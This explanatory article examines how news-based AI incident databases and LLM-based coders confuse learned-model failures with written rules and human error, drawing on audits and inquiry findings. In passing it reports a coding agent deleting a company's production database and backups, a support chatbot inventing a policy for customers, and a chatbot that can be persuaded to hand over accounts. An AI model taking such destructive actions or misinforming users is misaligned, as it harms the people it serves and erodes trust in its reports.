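# How misclassified incidents distort the evidence about AI failures

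## AI incident records and the causes they mix together

An AI incident is an event of alleged harm or near harm in which an artificial intelligence system played an important part. Researchers and policymakers use several public collections of these incidents, drawn mainly from news reports, to learn how and how often AI goes wrong. An entry may involve a model that behaved in a way its developers never programmed, a conventional program that followed its instructions exactly, or a police officer who used a working camera system to track his wife.

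The largest collection of AI incidents that human editors maintain includes Robodebt, a scheme in which the Australian government's welfare agency compared benefit records with tax data and demanded money back where the two disagreed. According to a case study by the Australian National University (ANU), the program badly miscalculated what people owed because it worked on averages. Someone who earned wages for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half could appear to have earned wages all year. The program applied its fixed averaging formula as written. The collection also includes an incident involving Cursor, a coding tool from the company Anysphere. In April 2025, Cursor's support chatbot told customers about a new login policy that did not exist and that nobody had written into the chatbot.

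The AI Incident Database (AIID) lists Robodebt as *Incident 57* and the invented policy as *Incident 1039*. Software labelled both entries using a taxonomy developed at MIT, and gave them the same main cause ("AI"), timing ("Post-deployment") and intent ("Unintentional"). On the Robodebt page, however, coders from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) noted that the system is probably plain automation and falls outside their definition of AI. An older round of CSET coding on the same page wrongly gives "No" for public-sector deployment, although a government department ran the program.

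### Rules, learned models and people

Hand-written rules are program logic that people specify line by line, such as a tax formula or a script that locks an account after five wrong passwords. Rules can do enormous damage, but an investigator with access to the code can usually find the faulty line and reproduce the fault. A learned model gets its behaviour from training on data. Its developers choose the data and the training method, but they have to test the model to find out what it does. A large language model, which generates text by predicting likely continuations, can produce a false statement about a policy as fluently as a true one.

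Many systems combine learned models with ordinary code. A self-driving car has learned perception and a good deal of hand-written control code. A support chatbot may have been given permission, also in hand-written code, to change a customer's login details. If a thief persuades that chatbot to hand over an account, the incident happens both because the model complied and because somebody wrote the permission without requiring a second check.

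Human error means a mistake by someone who designed, configured, operated or supervised a system. The term is contested because an operator's mistake may result from a design that made it likely. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2020) used the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes as an example. The AIID grouped 18 reports on the crashes under one incident number, partly because people disagree about how far technology or human factors were at fault.

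Four codes keep these causes apart in what follows. They describe what the best available evidence supports, whatever the database label happens to be.

| Code | What the evidence points to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Logic that people wrote out produced the harm | Robodebt's averaging of income |
| People | Someone made a mistake or a harmful decision, or misused a system | Robodebt's managers, who did not act on obvious defects |
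| Learned model | The harm came from an output or action that training produced and nobody wrote out | The policy that Cursor's chatbot invented |
| Cannot tell | Public evidence does not separate the other three | The sudden logouts that sent Cursor's customers to the chatbot, going by the database entry alone |

One incident may carry several codes, and often should. In April 2026 a coding agent, a language model with the power to run commands, deleted the production database of the rental-software company PocketOS. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an automated news monitor, attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". The AI Incident Database's record of the same event adds that the agent used a broadly scoped access token, a digital key that let it delete a storage volume while it was working on a test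 environment. A reader of the OECD entry alone would probably have assigned only the code "learned model", but the detail about the token adds "people".

### From news report to database entry

McGregor modelled the AIID on aviation's accident records and on CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The Partnership on AI, an organisation of companies and non-profits, first hosted the project. Because its members disagreed about a great deal, McGregor kept official analysis out of the design and let outside groups add their own taxonomies. This is why Incident 57 has a CSET note that conflicts with the machine-made label beside it.

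The Cursor case shows the usual route into the collection. Customers were logged out when they switched devices, and one posted about it on the forums Hacker News and Reddit. Fortune magazine then reported that the company's support AI "went rogue". Each article added to the AI Incident Database (AIID) becomes a numbered report, such as *Report 5152*, and an editor attaches it to an incident, which has its own title, summary and fields. The Cursor case, Incident 1039, has three reports, which are the Fortune story and two general articles from the *New York Times* and Newser about chatbots' growing tendency to invent things.

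The editor wrote the summary cautiously, with "reportedly" and "allegedly", but the fields are less precise. The developer field includes "Unknown LLM developer", so the entry does not identify the model that made the mistake. The field headed "Alleged implicated AI systems" lists both the chatbot and the "Cursor login system", although nothing in the entry suggests that the login system used AI. The editors' own rules explain why. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines this field to include both technical and nontechnical systems, but the heading on the public page calls them all AI.

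An AI Incident Database chart shows somewhat under 100 incidents in November 2020 and slightly over 400 in December 2022. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) later counted 1,460 incidents and 5,866 submissions. Of those submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, most of whom happen to read about an event and submit the article.

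Higher numbers circulate because the AI Incident Database (AIID) home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, showed an Incident 1697 in September 2026, but that number is an identifier, not a count. Identifiers also don't follow the order of events. For example, a 2022 news story about a Kansas police lieutenant became Incident 1690 nearly four years later. Editors' interests also affect which incidents are added. Of the 148 identifiers that the AIID added between May and July 2026, a visible cluster came from Kosovo. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) explained that reports about manipulated election videos had prompted a deliberate search back through the local press, and warned readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

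The second large collection works without an editor at the gate. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* lays out the steps:

1. A commercial service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, groups those about the same happening into "events" and tags them by concept. AIM takes only the events with AI-related tags.
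2. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter, working from a summary.
3. Models then classify the individual articles from their full text. If most of an event's articles get a different label, the event takes that label.
4. Another model writes the title, summary, harm type and other details from three articles in highly ranked outlets, and checks whether the event duplicates an older one.

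The OECD defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. The published method has no step for checking whether a system learned from data or followed a formula. Timing is also a problem, because the pipeline gathers articles for four days after an event and the models write the details when the entry is first added, while official findings about cause tend to arrive months later. A later finding is likely to become a second entry, leaving the first entry's account of cause unchanged.

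Mengesha and colleagues counted 14,530 entries in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM), of which 9,218 were incidents and 5,312 were hazards. By mid-November 2026 the monitor listed about 19,051 entries. Its methodology page gives the number of new entries per day as around 10 in one place and 30 in another. The higher figure fits this growth better, because adding the extra 4,500 entries at ten a day would have taken more than a year.

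AIM is roughly ten times the size of the AIID, but it doesn't cover ten times as many events. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for American cases involving chatbots and self-harm and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about general patterns, three individual cases remained.

A third collection, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incident and Controversy (AIAAIC) Repository, started in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies* quotes an undated description of the repository as having more than 1,000 entries, so that figure is only a minimum.

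### Three boundaries around "AI system"

Whether Robodebt belongs in a collection of AI incidents depends on how the collection's maintainers define an AI system. Atherton and McGregor start from capabilities that people commonly associate with human intelligence, such as prediction, classification and the use of language. They define an AI system as the whole arrangement in which such a capability plays a meaningful part, which may include sensors, rules, databases, human operators and office routines.

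Under the current guide, which dates from October 2026, an automated system does not necessarily count as an AI system. The system may include rules and people, but at least one component must have an AI capability, and an organisation calling its program "AI" is not enough. Robodebt's entry looks doubtful by that standard, since averaging an income figure is arithmetic. The entry is much older than the guide, and Atherton and McGregor want broad clean-ups of old records to run as planned projects with a defined scope, so an entry can stay on record after the criteria used to admit it have changed.

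Under the OECD's definition, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", such as forecasts, text or decisions about people. A system can meet this definition even if it stops learning after release. On a natural reading, Robodebt's formula does not meet it, because people had decided beforehand how the formula would produce its output. But the definition does not explicitly exclude such formulas, and AIM uses language models to apply it to news articles, which seldom describe how a program works.

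The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses nearly the same definition but narrows it. Recital 12, part of the explanatory preamble, excludes systems based solely on rules that people have defined for carrying out operations automatically. Robodebt would therefore be excluded, but the word "solely" means that a fixed formula with a learned component attached may still count as AI. The recital also includes some techniques that reason from knowledge people have encoded, so even the EU's narrower definition does not exactly separate hand-written rules from learned models.

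A researcher who switches from one collection to another, or from a collection to a legal definition, is therefore likely to start studying a different kind of event without noticing.

### What "implicated" means

The AIID defines an event as an incident only if an AI system is "implicated". Under the guide, an editor imagines the event without the system and without anything it did, failed to do or had the power to do, and asks whether much the same harm would probably have followed. If so, the system is not implicated. This is the but-for test from law. Atherton and McGregor add that an implicated system need not be the sole or dominant cause, and that calling a system implicated does not prove that it had a technical defect.

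The reason is that the test looks for conditions the harm needed, and most events have many. Removing either PocketOS's coding agent or the over-powerful token would have saved the database, so both pass the test, which cannot rank them. The same problem arises with the consulting firm Deloitte's report for the Australian government, which contained fabricated citations and led to a partial refund. The OECD's *Deloitte Refunds Australia After AI-Generated Report Errors* (2025) attributes the fabrications to OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the government received them only because Deloitte delivered the report with the errors still in it.

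The problem is clearer in two police cases, incidents 1690 and 1697, in which American officers used licence-plate readers to track people in their private lives. The officers could not have tracked them in that way without the readers, so the systems count as implicated. But the readers worked as intended, so the right code is "people", which a count of implicated systems cannot show.

Whether a harm depended on automation also varies with how specifically one describes the harm. The 39 reports attached to Incident 57 include a *Guardian* story whose headline dates unlawful debts to before 2015. This suggests that some of the harm did not depend on the automated program, though the hundreds of thousands of wrong notices surely did.

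The but-for test can also clear a system that failed. Suppose a model misses a tumour on a scan, and the tired radiologist checking it would have missed the tumour anyway. The patient would probably have been harmed even if the model had been right, so the test excludes a real model error.

The AIID's exclusions remove further evidence. Atherton and McGregor presume against including benchmark failures, demonstrations of an attack that nobody has used, and routine outages. They leave out a hallucination that someone catches in a private draft, and a leak of employee data from a company's AI program if ordinary access controls were to blame and no AI component caused the exposure. These exclusions are sensible for a record of harm, but they mean that the collection mostly omits model mistakes that people catch in time.

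The automated sorting in AIM, the OECD's monitor, can be much more permissive. In November 2026, an outage of more than 12 hours hit Microsoft's Outlook, Teams and AI assistant, Copilot. AIM filed it as an AI incident. The machine-written explanation for the label includes Microsoft's denial that AI caused the failure, but one of the reasons it gives is that Copilot "was affected". That doesn't show that Copilot caused the outage. If Microsoft's account is right, the outage would have happened without AI, so it fails the but-for test.

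The distinction between AI being implicated in an incident and causing it is also lost as others reuse the data. In a note to its chart of AIID figures, *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, Our World in Data describes the database as tracking cases such as fatal accidents or wrongful arrests "caused by AI systems", which is a considerably stronger claim than the AIID's editors make.

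### Broad labels, mistaken labels and missing cases

Only some of these entries are mistakes. AIAAIC states on its spreadsheet that it covers algorithms and automation as well as AI, so Robodebt would belong there. The MIT-derived label on Incident 57 does seem to be a mistake, because it lists "AI" as the main cause of harm from a program that probably contained no AI.

Including a broad range of incidents has advantages. McGregor built the AIID for people such as product managers and corporate risk officers, who want to know what can go wrong before they deploy a system. An official about to automate debt collection can learn more from Robodebt than from most chatbot mishaps, regardless of what software it used. Outsiders also rarely know at first which technique a system uses, so requiring proof before adding an incident would exclude many that belong in the database.

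Reusing a broad collection to answer a narrow question can mislead. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails* (2025), for instance, develops a taxonomy of "AI incident types" from AIAAIC's entries. Such a taxonomy can describe harms from automated systems well, but it can't show much about learned models in particular unless the entries are first sorted by technique.

An answer to that narrower question can be wrong in two ways. A false inclusion is an event counted as a failure of a learned model when it was not one. A missed case is a real failure of a learned model that is recorded under another cause or not recorded at all. Statisticians measure these errors with specificity and sensitivity, respectively. False inclusions are easier to find because they are in the database, where anyone can check them.

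Incident databases also miss cases. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a case must pass: someone must detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, make a record that survives, and pass it to someone who reports it; then the database must pick up the report and judge it in scope. The losses compound. If each filter let through, for illustration, 70 percent of cases, about 12 percent would reach the database. In practice, some cases pass more easily than others. A chatbot's shocking reply to an American customer is likely to get through, but if a credit-scoring model quietly penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country, people may not detect the harm or recognise it as an AI failure.

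At the second filter, recognition, people can mistake a model's failure for human error. In Incident 1695, an AI scribe, a tool that writes up medical appointments, added a false claim about psychedelic mushrooms to the record of an Australian patient, Rebecca Green. Green knew that software was transcribing the appointment because the urologist had asked for consent. A patient who had not known would have seen a false statement in a doctor's notes and reasonably blamed the doctor.

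## Audits of news-based incident databases

A researcher can check a database for false inclusions by recoding a batch of entries without using the existing labels. Several groups have done similar recoding, though usually to describe harms or to collect data on reliability. None of the groups below set out to count the entries in which a learned model is blamed for something that a person or a written rule did. Their figures bear on that question only indirectly, and how they should be read depends heavily on what each group asked its coders.

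### Coders who could answer "maybe"

CSET's *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) counts an incident as AI harm if someone or something experienced a harm, or a reasonable risk of one, that follows directly from the behaviour of an AI system. For the AI Incident Database, it uses a narrow definition of AI that covers machine learning and "other contemporary AI techniques" but excludes statistical and rule-based algorithms and traditional automation. This boundary is close to the one between learned models and hand-written rules.

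The definition excludes two of their examples. American hospitals underestimated the risk to Black patients because their formula for kidney function included a multiplier for race. The formula caused the harm directly, but a formula of this kind isn't AI. In Delhi in 2017, a driverless metro train hit a wall. The train did use AI, but it crashed because staff had failed to apply the brakes after a maintenance check. Under the four codes, the kidney formula is "rules" and the train is "people".

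Two coders classified each incident independently, colleagues reviewed their work, and CSET then checked a random selection before publication. According to the coders' instructions, on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, it can be hard to tell AI from an automated system or an expert-rules system, which applies specialists' knowledge as written rules. In such cases the coder should answer "maybe". The instructions also state that coders will probably lack the information to fill in the field for tools and methods, and should then enter "unclear".

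The instructions also set a slightly lower bar for cause than the published definition does. Hoffmann and Frase apply the but-for test, which requires that the harm would not have occurred had the technology acted differently, but a coder could answer "yes" if the harm *may* not have occurred. This probably let in some cases where the technology was only weakly connected to the harm.

The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page shows the yes, no and maybe answers in a chart, without a table of totals. It has two tables by economic sector, one for all coded incidents and one for those that meet CSET's definition of AI harm.

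| Sector | Tags, all coded incidents | Tags, incidents meeting the definition | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 82 | 59 | 72% |
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 35 | 19 | 54% |
| Transportation and storage | 28 | 21 | 75% |
| Law enforcement | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| Education | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| Health and social work | 15 | 7 | 47% |
| Public administration | 13 | 9 | 69% |
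| All sectors, including those not shown | 268 | 174 | 65% |

The tables count tags, and one incident can carry several, so they don't show that 35 percent of the incidents involved no AI. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) counted 214 incidents coded under this taxonomy, so the 268 tags probably describe noticeably fewer than 268 incidents.

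An incident can also fail the definition because nobody was harmed. In 2020, a Scottish football club's AI camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Hoffmann and Frase use the case to show how reasonable people can disagree about whether anyone was harmed.

The 35 percent is therefore best read as a rough upper limit on the share of coded incidents that involved no AI system, assuming the coders judged correctly. The share of false inclusions could be higher, because CSET's definition deliberately includes two kinds of incident that aren't failures of a learned model: misuse, such as deepfake pornography, and systems that worked as intended but had harmful consequences.

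Neither paper reports how often two coders disagreed about whether a system was AI. Paeth and colleagues, some of whom worked on the taxonomy, report that better definitions and more specific questions reduced the variation between coders but didn't remove it, partly because coders had different cultural and personal experiences. Hoffmann and Frase found more disagreement about intangible harms, such as bias, than about deaths and injuries, but disagreement about harm is weak evidence of how reliably coders can identify AI.

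According to the notes published with the taxonomy, CSET coded nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, then stopped. That is about a fifth of the 1,460 incidents that Mengesha and colleagues later counted in the AIID. The careful human coding therefore covers mostly older entries and very few of the many recent incidents involving chatbots and coding agents.

CSET's first round of coding used an earlier taxonomy and covered 100 incidents, with a free-text field for the tools and techniques involved. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, the most common tag in that field was "machine learning", on 19 incidents, followed by "facial recognition" and "open-source" with six each. Because coders could write whatever they liked, a missing "machine learning" tag doesn't mean that a system didn't use it. A system tagged "facial recognition", for example, has almost certainly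 learned from data. Researchers therefore can't use the field to separate learned models from rule-based systems.

The field for causes in that first round is fuller, but its most common category can also describe faults in ordinary software. Coders chose "specification" for 45 incidents, "robustness" for 35 and "assurance" for 16, and marked 22 as unknown. Specification means that the system's behaviour did not match what its designers or operators wanted, which covers both a badly written formula and a model trained towards the wrong goal. The coders also classed 72 of the 100 incidents as accidents, meaning that the system had acted in a way its owners did not expect, which can also happen with a faulty script.

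### Causes marked as known or potential

The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy directly addresses the technical causes of AI incidents. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) start from the observation that outsiders seldom know an incident's exact cause but can often make an informed guess.

A coder first records the system's goal, such as translation, which the news report nearly always makes clear. The coder then looks up earlier incidents with the same goal to see what methods those systems used, and infers the likely method in the new case. From the goal, the method, the earlier incidents and general expertise, the coder infers the technical cause. The coder marks each label "known" if it is nearly certain or "potential" if it is probable, and attaches the passage that supports it.

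Marking guesses as guesses improves on a single "cause" field, but the procedure also lets old guesses influence new ones. If an early coder attributes a translation error to biased data when the cause was a hand-written word list, the next coder to look up translation failures will find that label and may repeat the mistake. The labels would then agree but be wrong.

Pittaras and McGregor tried the system on 41 incidents, about 12 percent of the AIID at the time, with PhD-level machine learning and safety researchers as coders. The coders marked 48.68 percent of the labels as known, meaning they were nearly certain of them, and 51.32 percent as potential. These figures combine goals, methods and causes, but the paper's averages allow a rough estimate for methods and causes alone. With 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 causes per incident, the coders must have assigned about 304 labels, of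 which about 148 were known. If all of the roughly 49 goal labels were known, only about 99 of the 255 method and cause labels were, or 39 percent.

More recent counts appear to label a larger share of causes as known rather than potential. On the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, the five most common known causes total 232 labels, and the five most common potential causes total 110. Later incidents may have been better documented, or coders may have become more willing to call a cause known.

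Some of the known causes explain very little. The most common, assigned to 68 incidents, is "generalization failure", which means that a model performed badly on inputs unlike those it learned from. A coder can infer this from almost any mistake a model makes in public. "Lack of transparency", assigned to 42, may make a harm hard to notice or contest without having caused it.

The same page shows that coders listed "conditional logic", meaning hand-written if-then rules, as a potential technology in 20 incidents. Paeth and colleagues counted 188 incidents with GMF labels in 2024, so the share would be about one in nine. The 20 incidents can't serve as a count of false inclusions, because coders only suspected that the systems used such rules, and some of the systems may also have had a learned component.

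GMF can't measure how many incidents people caused, either. Paeth and colleagues explain that it is a taxonomy of technical failures, while the AIID also includes harm without any technical failure, such as harm from a deepfake that works as its maker intended. They suggest leaving such incidents uncoded. That is sensible for engineers looking for faults, but it means GMF's figures describe only a selected part of the database.

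### Smaller recounts

Hong and colleagues, statisticians who study reliability, read 126 AIID incidents for *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) and judged that 72 of them, or 57 percent, concerned reliability. Of those 72, 29 involved deaths or injuries. The other 43 percent of incidents were not necessarily mislabelled, because in this field a system is reliable if it keeps performing its intended function for a given time under given conditions. An officer's abuse of a working camera system would therefore not be among the 72. A crash caused by faulty hardware could be, since a broken processor counts as a failure just as a wrong prediction does.

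*Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes the cleaned dataset, which has a column for the algorithm and another for the cause. The columns are well chosen, but their contents are disappointing because the coders could only use what journalists had written. "Self-driving systems" are among the most frequent algorithms, although a self-driving system is a whole product and not a single algorithm. The leading causes include "inaccuracy" and "prediction errors", which describe what was wrong with the output but don't explain why.

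A larger study, *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), covered all 874 incidents that the AIID contained in January 2025. Two authors independently assigned each incident one or more categories, drawn from the kinds of AI failure that developers had described to them. This suits the study's purpose of comparing developers' worries with the record. But if every incident receives at least one type of AI failure, the coding cannot identify entries that weren't AI failures.

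Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined six AIAAIC entries from 2024 with a global scope and concluded that three might not qualify as AI incidents, depending on the definition. Two concerned how Adobe and OpenAI had obtained training material. The third concerned scientific journals that published papers with AI-generated introductions, which Agarwal and Nene attributed to the authors' ethics and the journals' screening.

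Three disputed entries out of six do not establish an error rate, because six entries that happened to match a filter are far too few and AIAAIC openly collects controversies as well as incidents. All three disputed cases involved learned models, and the doubt was about whether an incident had occurred or who was responsible for it, not about the technology. Agarwal and Nene recommend regular quality audits of incident databases, including checks for misclassification. Their example shows that an auditor would first have to decide which kind of misclassification to look for.

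### How rarely developers explain themselves

Developers and the organisations that deploy their systems could settle many of these questions, since they have the code and the logs. In 2023 the AIID's editors began tagging reports that contained an official response from a developer or deployer. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined the results of this tagging in a copy of the database with 962 incidents and 4,743 reports.

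Only 48 incidents had any tagged response, and 97 percent of the tagged reports did not meet the database's own definition of a response. Many of them described reactions from victims, parents or legislators. Only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. The paper gives the number of tagged reports as both 163 and 64, but 163 fits the 97 percent figure, since five is 3 percent of 163.

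Richards and colleagues found that even in the five statements, the companies expressed an intention to learn but did not explain what they were learning or would do differently. One of the five was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist and antisemitic messages within a day of its release in 2016.

Replies that journalists had to ask for were often attempts to shift the blame. When a hospital algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors than its developer had advertised, the developer's spokesperson said that customers could tailor the model. That may have been true, but a coder who accepted the statement would move part of the cause from "learned model" to "people" on the word of the company that sold the model.

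*Who is Responsible When AI Fails*, which examined 202 incidents from 2023 and 2024, also acknowledges that problems known only inside companies and government agencies were missing or underrepresented because those organisations disclose so little. A database built from the news therefore offers more evidence about visible outputs than about the decisions behind them.

### Coding by machine

Human coding is slow, and language models now produce most labels on recent entries. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the MIT AI Incident Tracker's software, which labelled "AI" as the main cause of Robodebt. The software calls a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet twice for each incident. In the first call, the model summarises the reports and chooses the type of risk and the causal labels. In the second, it rates the severity of the harm using only structured facts about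 the harm.

Mylius separated the two steps because commentary in the original articles had contributed to wrong severity ratings. But the causal labels come from the first call, when the model's input still includes the commentary. If an article claims that an AI "went rogue", that claim is part of the text the model uses to assign a cause.

According to the AI Incident Database's MIT page, the tool has labeled AI as the main cause of 699 incidents (71 percent), humans as the main cause of 281, and "other" as the main cause of 8. The definition refers to whoever or whatever "is *presented* as the main cause", so the label reflects how an article describes the incident. The options don't include ordinary software, so a program made of hand-written rules must be classified as AI, human or other.

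The software classified only 8 of 988 incidents as "other", meaning neither AI nor a human fitted, which is suspiciously few. CSET's coders needed a "maybe" for systems that might be rule-based, and GMF's coders suspected if-then rules in 20 incidents from a much smaller set. The 71 percent is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of incidents that learned models caused.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports the only published test of the tool's accuracy. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified 10 incidents, then agreed on a joint answer for each label. The team compared eight language models with those joint answers. On the causal labels, every model agreed with the joint answers comfortably more than the reviewers had agreed with each other. Even the reviewers reached only fair agreement on severity, at 0.31 on a scale where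 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 4.6 did best overall and matched or exceeded the human level on all five sets of labels, after the team clarified its instructions for one set.

This result is encouraging about the models' ability to read, but the comparison favours them. Each model was scored on how often it matched the reviewers' joint answer, while the human benchmark was how often the reviewers had matched each other. If the reviewers disagree on 10 labels out of 30 and settle each dispute in favour of one of them, they agree with each other 67 percent of the time, but each matches the joint answer 83 percent of the time on average. A model that scored 75 percent would then beat the published benchmark and still be worse than a typical reviewer.

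The causal labels are also easy to guess. They cover the main cause, the intent and the timing, and 958 of the 988 machine-coded incidents are labeled "post-deployment" for timing. A coder who answered "AI, unintentional, post-deployment" every time, without reading any reports, would match about 75 percent of the tool's causal labels across the database. The test sample had a different mix of incidents, so that figure doesn't apply to it exactly, but a plain percentage of matches still makes the causal labels look more dependable than they are.

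The team also scored its instructions on the same 10 incidents it had used to refine them, and plans a larger study with separate incidents held back. MIT advises users to treat trends in the tracker as indicative and to confirm them by other means. Earlier spot-checks by Mylius suggested that about 20 percent of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's.

For questions of cause, the most important detail of the test is that the reviewers could use only the articles the models read, not outside information or their own knowledge. If an article wrongly blamed an AI system, an answer had to repeat that error to be marked correct.

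The OECD gives no accuracy figure on the methodology page of its monitor, AIM, and says it does not independently verify the information it receives from news outlets. It says it uses OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o to sort events and o3-mini to write the details. Entries from before November 2024 came from older machine-learning methods, and the OECD has been relabelling them.

AIM's majority vote among an event's articles is a partial safeguard, but it doesn't address what caused the event. Newspapers also reprint one another's stories. If five outlets run the same agency story, all five votes may rest on one reporter's understanding of the event.

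### The first ten entries

The table applies the four codes to the AIID's incidents 1 to 10 to illustrate how hard it is to assign causes. It can't serve as an estimate, because all ten incidents happened before large language models reached the public and a different coder could reasonably change several rows.

| Incident | What happened | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The YouTube Kids app showed children disturbing videos | People; cannot tell | People made and uploaded the videos. News coverage does not establish whether the filter that missed them relied on learned models, rules or both |
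| 2 | A robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent and workers needed hospital treatment | Cannot tell | The robot may have misjudged something, followed a fixed routine, or met a can that someone had stored badly |
| 3 | Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed | Rules; people | Engineers had written the flight-control logic, and people decided how to design and disclose it |
| 4 | An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona | Learned model; people | The car's model struggled to classify a person crossing away from a crosswalk, and the safety driver was not watching the road |
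| 5 | Surgical robots malfunctioned over many years | None fits | Surgeons steer these robots by hand, and many of the reports describe broken or burnt parts |
| 6 | Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist messages | Learned model; people | Tay picked up language from users, some of whom set out to corrupt it |
| 7 | Wikipedia's maintenance bots kept undoing one another's edits | Rules | Most of these bots were scripts that volunteers had written |
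| 8 | An Uber test car ran a red light in San Francisco | Cannot tell | Uber and journalists gave conflicting accounts |
| 9 | Teachers in New York contested scores from an algorithm | People; depends on the definition | A statistical model fitted to test results produced the scores, and officials decided to judge teachers by them |
| 10 | Scheduling software gave Starbucks staff erratic hours | People; cannot tell | Managers chose to use the schedules. Whether the software's forecasts were learned is unclear |

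Only incidents 4 and 6 clearly deserve the code "learned model", and people contributed to both. A coder who counted every doubtful system as a learned model could add incidents 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10. The count for the same ten entries therefore ranges from two to seven, mostly because facts about how the systems worked are missing, and better training for coders would not supply those facts.

Incident 9 is an exception because the problem there is one of definition. A fitted statistical model gets its weights from data, so it is a learned model in the broad sense. But CSET excludes statistical algorithms and would probably answer "no" or "maybe". Incident 5 doesn't fit the scheme at all because no code covers a part that snaps. Cases like this are a reason not to force every entry into "rules", "people" or "learned model".

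In Incident 8, an Uber car ran a red light in December 2016, and Uber blamed the human driver. Early in 2017, journalists who had seen internal documents reported that the car had been driving itself and that its mapping software had missed the signal. Hoffmann and Frase accordingly describe the incident as a near miss in self-driving mode. The entry's citation also gives the date as August 2014, so anyone using it to plot incidents by year would put this one in the wrong year.

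### What rereading the news can establish

Agreement between coders measures whether they read the evidence in the same way, so it can be high even when the evidence is wrong. If two coders had classified incident 8 in the week after it happened, both would have read Uber's statement and probably chosen "people". A few months later, both would have changed their minds.

Audits of this kind are good at finding errors that can be seen by checking an entry against the articles or the database's definitions, such as a public agency marked as private, a date that contradicts the story, an outage that no AI component caused, or a label that doesn't match its definition. They can also show how often the articles don't establish a cause. When GMF's experts mark half their labels as "potential", or CSET tells coders to expect "unclear", a chart that assigns every incident a definite cause must contain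 a lot of guesswork.

Audits of news-based databases cannot correct a mistake that all the articles about an incident share. They also cannot measure sensitivity, the share of real model failures that a database identifies. If an auditor finds that 80 of 100 entries labelled as model failures are correct, the database may have identified 80 of 90 real failures or 80 of 10,000. Rereading the 100 entries gives the same result either way, because the missed failures are not among them.

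More disclosure would help, up to a point. Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that are unavailable to outsiders from facts that nobody can recover, for instance because a company never kept the logs or someone destroyed them. They add that any but-for judgement concerns events that never happened, so some doubt remains even when reporting is compulsory. Still, good evidence can make a large difference. Richards and colleagues point to a study of incident 4, the fatal Uber crash, in which the researcher Carl Macrae identified 24 sources of risk, ranging from the technology to the organisation and its culture. Macrae could do this because official investigators had examined the crash and published their findings.

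## Cases where an inquiry established the cause

Investigators and courts can obtain evidence that journalists rarely see, such as flight recorder data, source code and internal legal advice. Six well-known incidents in the collections went through an inquiry of some kind, so a reader can compare each incident's label with the inquiry's findings. In five of them, the findings are good enough to assign codes with some confidence. In the sixth, a dispute over an airline's chatbot, the tribunal decided who had to pay without learning how the chatbot worked.

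### Written procedures that the databases call AI

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. Boeing calls MCAS a "flight control law", an engineering term for a formula that turns sensor readings into movements of an aircraft's controls. Boeing designed it to act when a pilot was flying by hand, the flaps were up, and the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was high.

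The accidents followed much the same sequence:

1. An angle-of-attack sensor gave a false high reading. On the Lion Air flight the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one, and on the Ethiopian flight about 59 degrees higher.
2. MCAS took its input from that one sensor. The reading crossed the threshold, so MCAS pushed the nose down.
3. The pilots used switches on their control columns to bring the nose back up. That reset MCAS, and about five seconds later, with the reading still high, it could act again.
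4. The Lion Air crew countered it more than 20 times before they lost control.

The sensor figures come from the Ethiopian investigators' final report, which a contributor quotes at length in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 3*. The investigators concluded that the most probable cause was repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, triggered by the false reading. Every step in this sequence can be explained without a learned model.

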